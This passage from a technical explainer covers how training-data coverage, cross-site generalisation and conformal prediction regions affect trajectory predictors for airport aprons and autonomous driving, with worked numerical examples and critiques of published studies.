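However, the value used for an empty bin is arbitrary. Replacing the zero with one in a million gives a divergence of 1.06, and one in a billion gives 1.75.

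A different problem with the chi-squared test is that, with enough data, it rejects a dataset over any difference in proportions, however small. It accepts the dataset with 10.1% wet tracks because χ² is 0.2, below the critical value of 3.84. With 1.97 million tracks in the same proportions, χ² would be 22 and the test would reject the dataset.

### The German Aerospace Center's results

In August 2026, the DLR group applied all three measures to its simulated encounters. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) audited the data for two networks, one that advises pilots to climb or descend and one that advises them to turn. Each network had 1.97 million rows. These networks recommend manoeuvres rather than predict trajectories, but the audit covers only their input data, so the same method would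 work for a predictor.

The table shows five of the eight quantities, each divided into 100 bins. The ratings in brackets are the researchers' own.

| Quantity | Range used | Bins filled | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 93% | 90% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own vertical speed | 88% | 64% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Bearing of the other aircraft | 100% | 99% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
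| Relative heading | 100% | 95% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |
| Time to closest approach, vertical system | 375% | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |

Relative altitude would look satisfactory in an audit that checked only range and bins. The data span nearly the whole range of ±2,800 feet, but most values are within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution is much wider. The data for time to closest approach span 375% of its range in the operational design domain (ODD) because the simulations continued after the aircraft had passed each other. The values outside the ODD add nothing to coverage.

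The chi-squared test rejected even the time to closest approach, which was almost perfectly uniform, as intended. It did so for every number of bins the researchers tried, and they stopped using it as a criterion. EASA and Collins Aerospace had a related problem in an earlier study, where the test could reject data that visibly matched the target.

For relative altitude, the two remaining measures give conflicting results. Stefani and colleagues attribute this to the empty bins, which inflate KL divergence. But in their breakdown, most of the divergence comes from altitudes between a few hundred and about 2,000 feet from the centre, where the data are scarcer than the target requires.

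A more likely explanation is the scale of the published V values, which don't fit the formula printed in the paper. For time to closest approach, V is 0.0013, so the formula gives a χ² of at most 1,970,000 × 0.0013² = 3.3. That is far below the threshold of 123, and the test would have accepted the data instead of rejecting them. The paper's discussion describes further dividing χ² by the degrees of freedom (99 for 100 bins), which would make every V about ten times smaller.

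If this is what happened, V for relative altitude should be about 1.7, a clear fail on the same scale. All four quantities that fail on KL divergence would also fail on V, and time to closest approach would still be excellent. The two measures would then agree, so the study is weak evidence that they capture different aspects of a mismatch.

The ratings also depend on targets and thresholds that the researchers chose. They had no operational data, so they assumed the targets, for example a broad normal curve for altitude. They acknowledge that real encounters cluster near small altitude differences, so the target may describe operations less accurately than the data do. They counted a KL divergence of 0.5 or more as a fail and anything below 0.15 as good or excellent.

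The study compares one quantity at a time, so it can't detect a wrong mix of combinations. If half the tracks on an apron are in fog and half are in heavy traffic, each proportion may match its target even if no track has both.

Checking combinations before proportions seems better, because filling empty cells changes the proportions. Data added later to correct the proportions can't empty a cell, so full coverage is preserved. Stefani and colleagues recommend the opposite order, arguing that correcting the proportions adds data and would invalidate an earlier check of combinations. In either order, the engineer should repeat the checks on the final dataset.

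### Typical traffic and dangerous cases

A dataset that matches normal traffic contains few dangerous situations. If one apron movement in 1,000 is a near-conflict, a representative set of 20,000 tracks has about 20 of them. Collecting 500 in the same proportion would require 500,000 tracks, which takes 1,000 days at 500 movements a day. Adding 480 near-conflicts from other sources is much quicker, but it makes them about 24 times as common in the data as on the apron.

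Whether this harms the predictor depends on how the airport selects the extra tracks. Selecting them by an input, such as fog, changes how often fog appears in the training data but not how drivers behave in it. If the airport selects tracks by their outcome, that outcome looks more common than it is. For example, if 1% of drivers fail to give way to an aircraft and the airport adds failures until they make up 10% of the data, a predictor that fits the data will predict failure ten times too often, and the tractor would brake for drivers who were going to stop anyway.

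Hawkins and colleagues call for three separate datasets: development data to train and tune the model, internal test data for the developers' own checks, and verification data for a final test. The verification set is meant to make the model fail, so it concentrates on difficult combinations of conditions that are within the ODD but rare in normal operation. One of their examples is a car using its high beams on an icy road in fog and rain while another car approaches on the wrong side. The developers must not have access to this set, because they could then correct the individual cases without making the model more robust.

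A representative test set is still necessary, because the share of failures on a deliberately hard set doesn't indicate how often the predictor will fail at the site. The representative set can be judged by how closely its proportions match those at the site, and the hard set by how well it covers the dangerous combinations.

The other reply is to keep one enriched dataset and weight it. Each track receives the weight

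share at the site / share in the data

In the half-wet dataset, wet tracks get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and dry ones 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Suppose the average error is 1 m on dry tracks and 3 m on wet ones. The unweighted average is 2 m, but the weighted average, which is the expected error at the site, is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 m.

Weights work well for this kind of calculation but less reliably in training. Ashmore and colleagues warn that weighting can be ineffective for deep networks trained over many passes through the data. One reason is that a network that already fits every example has little error left for the weights to scale. Weighting also adds no information, so giving 20 near-conflicts 25 times the weight still leaves the predictor with only 20 near-conflicts to learn from.

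Weights can also reflect the harm that an error could cause. Pal and colleagues multiply the probability of each thinly covered state by a measure of that harm. On the apron, a gap that affects 0.1% of movements near taxiing aircraft could then rank above one that affects 1% of movements in an empty parking area. Choosing the harm values takes judgement, as does deciding to weight all cells equally. Stefani and colleagues accept that equal weighting can direct effort towards conditions that hardly ever occur.

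### Model error in each region

A filled cell shows that the predictor had data to learn from or was tested there, but its forecasts there may still be wrong. In Boston, data counts correlated only weakly with prediction errors, as described in the previous section, so counts can't replace measuring the error directly.

The engineer divides the envelope into regions and measures the error in each, using whole days or journeys held out of training.

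An overall average can hide a serious failure. Pal and colleagues split a model's accuracy into a well-supported part and a blind part, and the same arithmetic applies to distances:

average error = (1 − B) · E_supported + B · E_blind

B is the share of traffic in thinly covered regions. If B is 0.2%, and the error is 20 m in those regions and 2 m elsewhere, the average error is 2.04 m, only 4 cm more than if the error were 2 m everywhere.

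Small regions contain few test tracks, which limits what the results can prove. If a predictor has no misses in 20 independent tests, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. It takes about 300 tests without a miss to bring this limit down to 1%. Few of the 76,000 possible cells on the apron will ever have 300 tracks, so the engineer has to combine cells into larger regions, such as "above 8 m/s in visibility below 300 m". This gives a more precise estimate of the miss rate for the whole region, but it can hide a cell where the predictor misses often.

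A large error in a region with plenty of data needs a different response from one in a region with little data. If a constant-velocity model also does badly on the same tracks, the motion may be hard to predict; otherwise, the training is probably at fault. More recordings of the same kind may not help where data are already plentiful, because the error could come from a quantity missing from the list that defines the envelope, such as the load on a baggage train.

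If a region of the envelope has no data, there are no recorded paths to compare with the forecasts, so the error there is unknown. The airport can record or stage the missing situations, or remove the region from the predictor's operational design domain (ODD) and handle it another way.

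## How training can widen the range a predictor handles

An airport that finds a gap in its data can record some of the missing situations, but rarely all of them. Developers can also help the predictor cope better with missing situations by training it on far more driving, describing positions so that new roads resemble familiar ones, building the network to recombine familiar situations, or adapting it to the site. In controlled tests by Navarro and colleagues, mean final error rose by 11% to 21% on withheld scenes, which gives an idea of how much accuracy there is to recover.

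### More driving data

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, measured how Waymo's forecasting networks improve with scale. They used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, which gave 541 million training examples. They trained 84 networks with up to 118 million parameters and, for each of seven computing budgets, worked out the best balance between network size and number of examples. The loss followed the curve

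L(C) = a · C^b + L∞

Here C is the amount of computation, a and b are fitted constants (b is negative), and L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but doesn't cross. The curve fitted much better with the floor than without it, so the gains were already tapering off. The floor may come from the unpredictability of traffic or from limits in the dataset and the inputs. To make the best use of ten times the computation, a developer would need about 2.8 times as many examples and a network about 4.3 times as large.

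These results are averages over all driving, so they can improve even when predictions for rare scenes do not. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (2026) therefore gives each pattern of motion one rating for how rare it is and another for how badly a network handles it. Baniodeh and colleagues give no separate curve for rare scenes, and they note that uneventful driving, such as going straight, dominates their data.

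Their closest evidence on difficult scenes comes from simulation, where they turned the networks into planners and ran them through scenes selected for being interesting and varied. The number of failures fell as training computation grew. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports a less regular result, in which errors on recordings followed a power law but simulated driving performance did not.

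Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained camera-based planning networks on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving and tested them in geographically separate areas. Lane keeping, turns and lane changes all improved with more data, though at different rates. Lane changes made up only 3% of the data, but that is still about 250 hours in the largest training set. The result therefore shows that more data helps with uncommon manoeuvres, but not whether it helps with events a fleet has recorded only a few times.

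Ten times as much driving from the same source gives a network about ten times as many U-turns to learn from. But if a speed limit or a filter keeps every vehicle in that source at or below 15 m/s, the larger dataset won't contain one at 25 m/s either. Adding selected data can work better than adding more of everything. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), the 2024 scaling study found that adding rare scenarios was more effective than adding randomly sampled ones.

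### Generated scenes and altered copies

Some events are too rare or too dangerous to record in quantity, so developers generate examples of them. *OpenLongTail* (2026) converts videos from varied sources into the multi-camera format that a driving network needs. The scenes include police officers and workers directing traffic by hand. Adding converted scenes to a driving network's training data helped it plan paths better suited to unusual situations. That network plans its own vehicle's path, so the benefit may not carry over to predicting the paths of other road users.

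A generated trajectory can be wrong if the rule that produced it is wrong. Suppose a developer has recordings of vehicles braking from 15 m/s and wants examples at 25 m/s. Stretching each recorded path by 25/15 gives the right initial speed, but it increases the stopping distance from 22.5 m to only 37.5 m, while a vehicle braking at the recorded 5 m/s² would need 62.5 m. In the stretched examples, the vehicle brakes at 8.3 m/s², and a network trained on them would underestimate the stopping distance even more than the straight-line extrapolation described earlier.

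Another method makes altered copies of rare trajectories. *SAIL* (2026) moves a trajectory to a different position, deletes some of its points, cuts it short or reduces it to its main corners. The network uses the copies to learn which trajectories show the same manoeuvre, and trains on the originals to make forecasts. This can help it recognise a U-turn in a new place, but each copy still shows the same driver making the same decision as in the original.

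Adding altered copies of training scenes can also reduce accuracy on other datasets. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024) mirrored their Argoverse 2 training scenes so that left turns became right turns. Final error fell from 2.56 m to 2.50 m on Argoverse 2 but rose from 3.45 m to 3.53 m on Waymo. The differences are small, but a developer who tested only on Argoverse 2 would have kept the mirroring.

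Treating rare scenes differently doesn't guarantee a correct forecast either. *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that can identify a scene as rare. When a car unexpectedly reversed on a two-way road, the network still predicted that it would drive forward.

### Measuring position along the lane

The shape of a road affects every coordinate in a recording, so a new bend can make ordinary driving look unfamiliar to a predictor. A Frenet frame replaces a vehicle's x and y coordinates with its distance along the lane's centre line and its sideways offset from that line.

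Suppose a network was trained only on straight roads, and a car then follows a bend with a 50 m radius at a steady 10 m/s.

| Second | Ordinary coordinates (m) | Lane coordinates (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9.9, 1.0) | (10, 0) |
| 2 | (19.5, 3.9) | (20, 0) |
| 3 | (28.2, 8.7) | (30, 0) |
| 4 | (35.9, 15.2) | (40, 0) |

The lane coordinates are the same as those of a car driving straight at 10 m/s, a case that appears many times in the training data. The network can forecast steady progress along the lane, and the software then converts the forecast back into a path that follows the bend.

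Converting to lane coordinates hides the bend even when it limits how fast a driver can go. At 25 m/s, following the same curve would take a sideways acceleration of v²/r = 12.5 m/s², more than tyres can provide, so the driver has to slow down first. In lane coordinates, the approach looks like a straight road with no need to brake. The network can predict the braking only if it also receives the curvature and has learned how drivers respond to it.

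The software also has to choose the right lane. Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, choose the centreline that best matches the vehicle's past positions in distance and shape. Before a fork, both branches may match equally well. If the software picks the straight branch and the car takes the bend, the car's path in lane coordinates is the one in the middle column of the table, which is as unfamiliar as the path before conversion. A parking area or open apron may have no suitable centreline.

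To test the method, Ye and colleagues grouped Argoverse scenes into ten clusters by the geometry of their lanes. They trained five networks on seven clusters and tested them on the other three, with and without lane coordinates. For three of the networks, the table shows the final error in metres of the best of six three-second forecasts.

| Network | Familiar roads, ordinary | Familiar roads, lane-based | New roads, ordinary | New roads, lane-based |
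|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network with map | 1.39 | 1.72 | 3.75 | 2.02 |
| HiVT | 1.21 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| LaneGCN | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.12 |

Lane coordinates reduced the error on new roads by 46% for the simple network, 9% for HiVT and 3% for LaneGCN. LaneGCN had the least to gain because its design already uses positions relative to many centrelines. Ye and colleagues describe the increase in error on familiar roads as slight, which is true of the stronger networks, but the simple network's error rose by 24%. All the roads came from one dataset, so the test doesn't cover changes in sensors or map format.

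### Restricting forecasts to smooth curves

A developer can also limit which paths a network is able to predict. EP ("Everything Polynomial"), a network introduced by Yao and colleagues in 2024, represents tracks, lanes and forecasts as polynomials instead of lists of points. For each possible future, it predicts position, velocity and acceleration at 3 and 6 seconds. Together with the current position, these give seven conditions along each axis, exactly enough to determine the seven coefficients of a sixth-degree polynomial.

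The forecast is therefore always smooth, and the network has less freedom to copy measurement noise. But a smooth curve can still require impossible braking, so requiring smoothness is a weaker restriction than using a motion model with physical limits. The network is also small, with about 0.3 million parameters.

Stronger restrictions can exclude movements that happen in real traffic. A motion model that lets vehicles travel only in the direction they point would have ruled out the correct forecast for the pickup towed at an angle in Phoenix. Simplified inputs also omit information. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* notes that EP receives none about barriers, construction layouts or turn signals.

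### Training on Argoverse 2, testing on Waymo, and the reverse

In January 2025, Yao and colleagues compared EP with two larger networks, QCNet (7.6 million parameters) and Forecast-MAE (1.9 million). They trained each network on Argoverse 2 and tested it on Waymo, then did the reverse.

The two datasets set different tasks, so the researchers first made them alike:

- Each scene has five seconds of history, and the score covers the next 4.1 seconds, because Waymo's recordings are shorter.
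- The map contains only lane centrelines and crosswalks, the elements that both datasets provide.
- Each scene has one target, which is visible throughout and is never the recording vehicle.

This left 199,908 training scenes from Argoverse 2 and 472,235 from Waymo. Removing the other map information hardly affected the two larger networks' accuracy on Argoverse 2.

The networks also differ in how they learn from the other agents in a scene. Forecast-MAE predicts a single path for each and gives those paths less weight in training. QCNet treats every agent like the target, giving each its own coordinates and six forecasts. The researchers built two versions of EP, with EP-F following Forecast-MAE's approach and EP-Q following QCNet's.

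The 2026 thesis on polynomial representations gives the results in metres, including those from a new run of QCNet. The table shows the final error of the most probable forecast. The percentages compare each transferred network with one of the same design trained on the test dataset.

| Network | Argoverse 2 scenes, trained on Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 scenes, trained on Waymo | Waymo scenes, trained on Waymo | Waymo scenes, trained on Argoverse 2 |
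|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 2.30 | 4.21 (+83%) | 2.18 | 3.37 (+54%) |
| Forecast-MAE | 2.46 | 4.07 (+66%) | 2.32 | 4.34 (+87%) |
| EP-F | 2.56 | 3.72 (+45%) | 2.16 | 3.45 (+60%) |
| EP-Q | 2.83 | 3.61 (+28%) | 2.16 | 2.94 (+36%) |

Yao and colleagues concluded that training on the larger Waymo dataset did not improve transfer. They based this on comparing each network's error on the new dataset with its error on the dataset it was trained on. QCNet's final error rose by 93% from Waymo to Argoverse 2 and by 46% in the other direction. However, the two errors in each comparison come from different test scenes, and the Argoverse 2 scenes are harder after the conversion.

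Most of the asymmetry disappears when the test scenes are the same. The average increase is about 55% on Argoverse 2 scenes and 60% on Waymo scenes, and three of the four networks lost less when they had trained on Waymo. The exception, QCNet, needed so much memory that the researchers had to limit it to 50 agents and 150 map elements per Waymo scene, which may have held it back. According to the thesis, the researchers had tuned all the training settings for Argoverse 2.

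The study's two training sets differ in source as well as size, so the study can't show whether a larger dataset transfers worse. Testing that would require training on different amounts of data from the same source.

Model design had a clearer effect. EP-Q had the lowest final error in both transfers, 13% to 14% below QCNet's, even though it was the least accurate of the four models when trained and tested on Argoverse 2. Its advantage was mainly in the most probable forecast. For the best of six forecasts, QCNet was more accurate on Waymo scenes (1.02 m against 1.15 m), and the two were nearly equal on Argoverse 2 scenes.

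Polynomials account for only part of EP-Q's advantage. Much of it came from learning from every agent, which gets more varied examples out of the same recordings. In the 2024 tests, which covered only the transfer from Argoverse 2 to Waymo, treating every agent like the target reduced QCNet's final error from 4.32 m to 3.37 m and EP's from 3.56 m to 2.94 m. In the reverse direction, it again helped EP but not QCNet. EP also transferred better than versions of the other networks cut down to 0.3 to 0.4 million parameters, so its small size doesn't explain its advantage.

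Training on the dataset the scenes came from mattered more than the choice among these designs. On both sets of scenes, the worst network trained on the matching dataset was more accurate than the best network trained on the other one.

### Recombining familiar situations

A site may combine familiar situations in a new way. Stoler and colleagues tested this case by withholding some pairings of an agent's own situation with the surrounding traffic. For each type of agent, software sorted the situations and the traffic into 11 groups each, giving 121 possible pairings.

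In the closed-world test, the withheld pairings were new, but both halves appeared in the training data in other pairings. In the open-world test, at least one half was completely absent. The researchers then made two additions to the MTR network:

- **Modules with adjustable weights.** Three layers of 12 small networks process the scene, and another network decides how much weight each gets, based on the agent's situation and the surrounding traffic.
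- **A difficulty estimate.** The network also learns to predict how large a Kalman filter's error will be after 2, 4 and 6 seconds.

The table shows the final error in metres for the best of six forecasts, averaged across levels of difficulty.

| Test | Network | Familiar pairings | Withheld pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | MTR | 4.63 | 4.99 (+8%) |
| Closed-world | MTR with both additions | 4.41 | 4.84 (+10%) |
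| Open-world | MTR | 4.33 | 5.15 (+19%) |
| Open-world | MTR with both additions | 4.28 | 5.01 (+17%) |

MTR's error rose less than half as much when only the pairing of situation and traffic was new, although both sets of withheld scenes were about 20% harder than the familiar ones for a Kalman filter. This suggests that a developer who can't record every combination should at least record every kind of situation and every kind of traffic once.

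The evidence for the two additions is weaker. Stoler and colleagues report reducing the average gap across three error measures from 5.0% to 2.8% in the closed-world test and from 14.7% to 11.5% in the open-world test. Those figures compare the improved network's error on withheld pairings with the original network's error on familiar ones. In the closed-world test, the improved network's final error was 10% higher on withheld pairings than on familiar ones, a slightly larger increase than the original's. The additions made the network about 3% more accurate on withheld pairings, but mostly by improving it in general. In the closed-world test, the modules alone reduced the final error from 4.99 m to 4.94 m, while the difficulty estimate alone reduced it to 4.85 m.

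Recombination also fails when one condition changes the effect of another. Suppose vehicles brake at 5 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one. The recordings show stopping distances of 10 m from 10 m/s and 40 m from 20 m/s on dry roads, and 12.5 m from 10 m/s on wet roads. A network that learns to add 2.5 m for a wet road will predict 42.5 m from 20 m/s, but the vehicle needs 50 m.

### Adapting the predictor to the site

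None of these methods can correct for local drivers who behave differently in the same situation, such as those who stop for a waiting pedestrian 30% of the time instead of 90%. A predictor can be corrected with local recordings, and a simple correction may not need many. If 30 out of 100 independent encounters end in a stop, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, which is easily small enough to rule out 90%.

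**Fine-tuning** continues the training of an existing network on recordings from the site, usually in small steps so that the network keeps most of what it has learned. The Amelia network had lower error at New Orleans when its training data included that airport, which suggests that local recordings help. But that version trained on all ten airports from the start, so the result doesn't show how well fine-tuning would work.

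Fine-tuning can also make a network worse at situations that the local recordings lack. If a month of recordings from the apron contains no emergency braking, nothing in the new training preserves the network's ability to forecast emergency braking. Mixing older recordings of such events into the new data reduces this risk.

**Small added modules** leave the original network unchanged. Suppose one of its layers has a 256 × 256 table of weights, W. The developer freezes W and adds the product of two much thinner tables, A (256 × 4) and B (4 × 256):

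W_site = W + A · B

Training on the site's recordings changes only the 2,048 numbers in A and B, about 3% as many as the 65,536 in W. With fewer numbers to fit, a small local dataset may be enough. Removing the addition restores the original network exactly. But the addition can't make up for missing inputs. If the network receives no information about the load on a baggage train, it can only learn an average over full and empty trains from local training.

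**Updates during operation** are possible because the correct answer to a forecast arrives by itself. If the predictor forecasts a van's next five seconds, the sensors will have recorded the van's actual path five seconds later, with no need for a person to label it. The software can then adjust the parameters θ:

θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(f_θ(s), y)

Here s is the scene at the time of the forecast, y is the path the van then took, L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the step size. The airport network would get a complete answer only after 50 seconds.

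These automatic labels are incomplete when the van disappears behind an aircraft, so the updates may leave out situations where vehicles hide one another. People's reactions to the system also affect the labels. If the baggage tractor brakes whenever it predicts that a van will pull out, the van's driver may go because the tractor has stopped, which makes the forecast seem correct. Most importantly, a label arrives only after the event, so it can't help the first time something dangerous happens.

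Navarro and colleagues mention methods that adapt a predictor using only a few examples or transfer a style of motion. They also note that researchers have tested such methods on different kinds of shift, which makes the results hard to compare.

If a predictor is updated while in use, each new version has to pass the tests for every region again, because forecasts for different regions share parameters. An update that improves forecasts for vans on a service road can change those for aircraft at a stand, even if the new data contain no aircraft, so earlier test results may not hold for the new version.

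A safer arrangement is to collect local recordings during operation but retrain the network offline. The developer tests the new version on held-out recordings, including the rare and dangerous cases, before installing it, and keeps the old version in case of problems. The same tests are easy to rerun, but the developer has to replace some of them occasionally, because repeatedly choosing the version that scores best gradually tunes the predictor to the test set.

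The checks have to include the software that uses the forecasts, because a new predictor can cause faults there, as in Waymo's school-bus recall. The developer also has to remeasure the forecasts' margin of error, because a planner that keeps the old margin may leave too little room.

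## Prediction regions and when their guarantees fail

Engineers can attach a margin of error to each forecast even when they can't close every gap in the training data. A prediction region is an area, such as a circle around the forecast, that should contain the future position with a chosen probability, so a planner can keep clear of the whole area. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the region's size from the predictor's past errors. It guarantees the chosen probability for any predictor, even a poor one, but only if new situations resemble the ones that produced those errors.

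### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a service road on an airport apron forks, and vans with identical recent tracks sometimes go left and sometimes right. More recordings of the same kind won't show which way the next van will go. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the behaviour itself or from noise in the measurements. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) gives the example of a construction site whose layout is missing from the training data.

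A predictor's own probabilities may reflect only how much outcomes vary, and not the uncertainty that comes from having few examples. Training pushes a network to match the frequencies in its recordings. If 7 out of 10 recorded vans went left, the best-fitting probability is 70%, the same as if 7,000 out of 10,000 had. But the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93% with ten vans, compared with 69% to 71% with 10,000.

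*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) treats the total uncertainty as a sum of the two kinds:

total covariance = aleatoric covariance + epistemic covariance

A common way to estimate the epistemic part is to train several networks from different random starting values and measure how much their forecasts differ. If each network predicts a spread of 2 m along the road, and the average positions they predict have a spread of 3 m, the total spread is √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 m. But the forecasts can be similar and all wrong. For example, ReLU networks trained on speeds up to 15 m/s would all tend to underestimate the stopping distance at 25 m/s.

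Conformal prediction measures total uncertainty without distinguishing between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025) points out.

### From past errors to a region

The usual version is called split conformal prediction, because it splits the recordings into a training set and a calibration set. To get a 90% region for a van's position in five seconds, an engineer would:

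1. Train the predictor without the calibration set, which here contains 99 tracks.
2. Run the predictor on each calibration track and measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions after five seconds.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the 90th smallest as the radius.
5. Draw a circle with this radius around every new forecast.

The general rule for n calibration tracks and an allowed miss rate of α is

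rank = (n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up

which gives 100 × 0.9 = 90. The new van's error makes 100 errors in all, and it is equally likely to have any rank among them. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the radius. The rule needs at least 1/α − 1 tracks, as *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) notes, so nine is the minimum for a 90% region.

A planner usually needs the van to stay inside its regions at every step of the forecast. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) use the union bound, by which the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances. For 20 steps and a total miss rate of 10%, each step can have a miss rate of 0.5%, so each region needs 99.5% coverage. That takes at least 1/0.005 − 1 = 199 tracks. With exactly 199, the radius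 at each step is the largest error recorded at that step, so a single bad track can set it.

The engineer can also give each track a single score by dividing its error at each of the 20 steps by a typical error for that step and taking the largest result. They then rank the 99 scores and take the 90th, without needing the union bound. The typical errors have to come from separate data.

### What the 90% refers to

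The ranking argument requires the calibration errors and the new error to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Errors from independent tracks in the same traffic meet this condition, unlike errors from successive steps of a single journey.

The guarantee applies to average coverage across all the traffic. Suppose 90% of vans drive straight on and 10% turn. If the regions contain 95% of the straight-driving vans but only 45% of the turning ones, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. This meets a 90% guarantee even though the regions miss more than half of the turns. Calibrating turns separately would fix this, but each group would then need enough tracks of its own. No method can guarantee useful regions for every input without further assumptions about the traffic.

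The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn. With 99 tracks, the actual coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 49,787 tracks from nuScenes in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They predicted each vehicle's position six seconds ahead by assuming constant velocity and heading, and drew 1,000 calibration sets of 1,000 tracks each. Coverage averaged 90.1%, but only 55% of the calibration sets gave 90% or more. A slightly higher rank raised this share to 89% and increased the average radius from 24.0 m to 24.8 m.

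### Calibrated on straight driving, tested on turns

At a new site, the errors may have a different distribution. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. One such event is that the error is no larger than the radius. If the distributions of errors differ by at most ε in total variation, the guaranteed coverage therefore falls from

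1 − α to 1 − α − ε

If a region is calibrated for 90% coverage and ε is 0.15, only 75% coverage is guaranteed. If ε is 0.05, an engineer can restore the 90% guarantee by calibrating for 95%. If ε is 0.1 or more, the engineer would have to calibrate for at least 100%, which no radius based on the recorded errors can guarantee.

Whether coverage holds at a new site depends on how much the prediction errors change, not how much the inputs change, a point that *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) also emphasises. Boston and Singapore have different road layouts and drive on opposite sides of the road, but Long and colleagues found that 90% of errors were below about 24 m in both cities, because constant-velocity prediction doesn't use the map or the side of the road.

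A change of manoeuvre had a much larger effect. Calibrating on vehicles driving straight and testing on turning ones reduced coverage from the intended 90% to 66.9%. The two error distributions must therefore differ by at least about 0.23 in total variation.

They also tested robust conformal prediction, which enlarges the radius enough for the coverage guarantee to hold under every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration data. They allowed errors to grow by up to 5 m and a further 5% of cases to change arbitrarily. One version guarantees coverage on average over calibration sets, and a stricter version guarantees it for nearly every set.

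| Method | Average coverage on turns | Calibration sets with at least 90% coverage | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 66.9% | 0% | 20.3 m |
| Robust, on average | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2 m |
| Robust, for nearly every set | 96.9% | 100% | 36.7 m |

The robust methods work only if the stated distance is large enough, and without recordings of turns, an engineer has to guess it. With recordings, the engineer could estimate the distance, but could also calibrate on them directly, which would give a radius of about 29.7 m, smaller than either robust version.

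A shift can also make the regions too large. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), regions calibrated on nuScenes vehicles travelling below 5 m/s contained 99.8% of the faster ones, against a target of 90%. The guarantee does not apply to this test, because it requires exchangeable errors, which all have the same distribution. The paper presents the result as evidence that the guarantee survives a change in distribution because it needs only exchangeability, but the result shows only that this shift did not push coverage below the target.

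Another of the paper's experiments is more useful for moving a predictor to a new site. It calibrated prediction regions on half the tracks from each of five pedestrian scenes held out of training, and coverage on the other half averaged 90.9%. A predictor trained elsewhere can therefore have valid regions if the calibration tracks are local, although the regions may be large. A hundred or so independent local tracks are much easier to collect than a new training set.

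### Reweighting the calibration data

If the site has the same kinds of input as the calibration set but in different proportions, and people respond to each input as before, an engineer can correct for the difference by weighting the calibration tracks. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced this method. As in an enriched test set, each track's weight w is the share of inputs of its kind at the site divided by their share in the data.

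The radius is then the smallest that contains errors with at least 90% of the total weight. That total includes the new track's weight, which is assigned to an infinite error. If the new track's weight exceeds a ninth of the calibration tracks' combined weight, the region is infinite.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration tracks are from wet surfaces, and the new site is wet half the time. Wet tracks get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and dry ones 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The radius now depends mostly on 100 tracks, so it is less certain. The effective sample size, a standard measure of this loss, is

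(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / (100 × 5² + 900 × 0.56²) ≈ 360

Larger weights can loosen coverage bounds. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one group of inputs is about 21 times as common in use as in the calibration data. Some bounds are then as loose as they would be with a calibration set 21 times smaller.

If the calibration set has no wet tracks, weighting cannot help, because there are no errors on wet surfaces to weight. The same is true at a site where vehicles travel at 25 m/s if every calibration track is below 15 m/s.

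*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) deals with this by leaving out new inputs that have too little support in the calibration data, so the guarantee applies only to the inputs that remain. In tests on predicting molecular properties, the method reduced the gap between intended and actual coverage by more than half compared with existing methods. On an apron, the tractor would still need some way to handle the vans left out.

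Even where the inputs overlap, the guarantee is exact only if the weights are exact. In practice, engineers have to estimate the weights, for example with a classifier trained to distinguish the site's inputs from the calibration inputs. Weighting also can't correct for drivers at the site who behave differently from drivers in the calibration data in the same situation.

### Regions that widen after a miss

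Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the regions during operation. *When World Models Lie* (2026) gives the usual rule:

α_next = α_now + λ · (α − miss)

Here α is the intended miss rate, α_now is the rate used for the current region, and λ sets the size of the adjustment. "Miss" is 1 if the true position fell outside the region and 0 otherwise.

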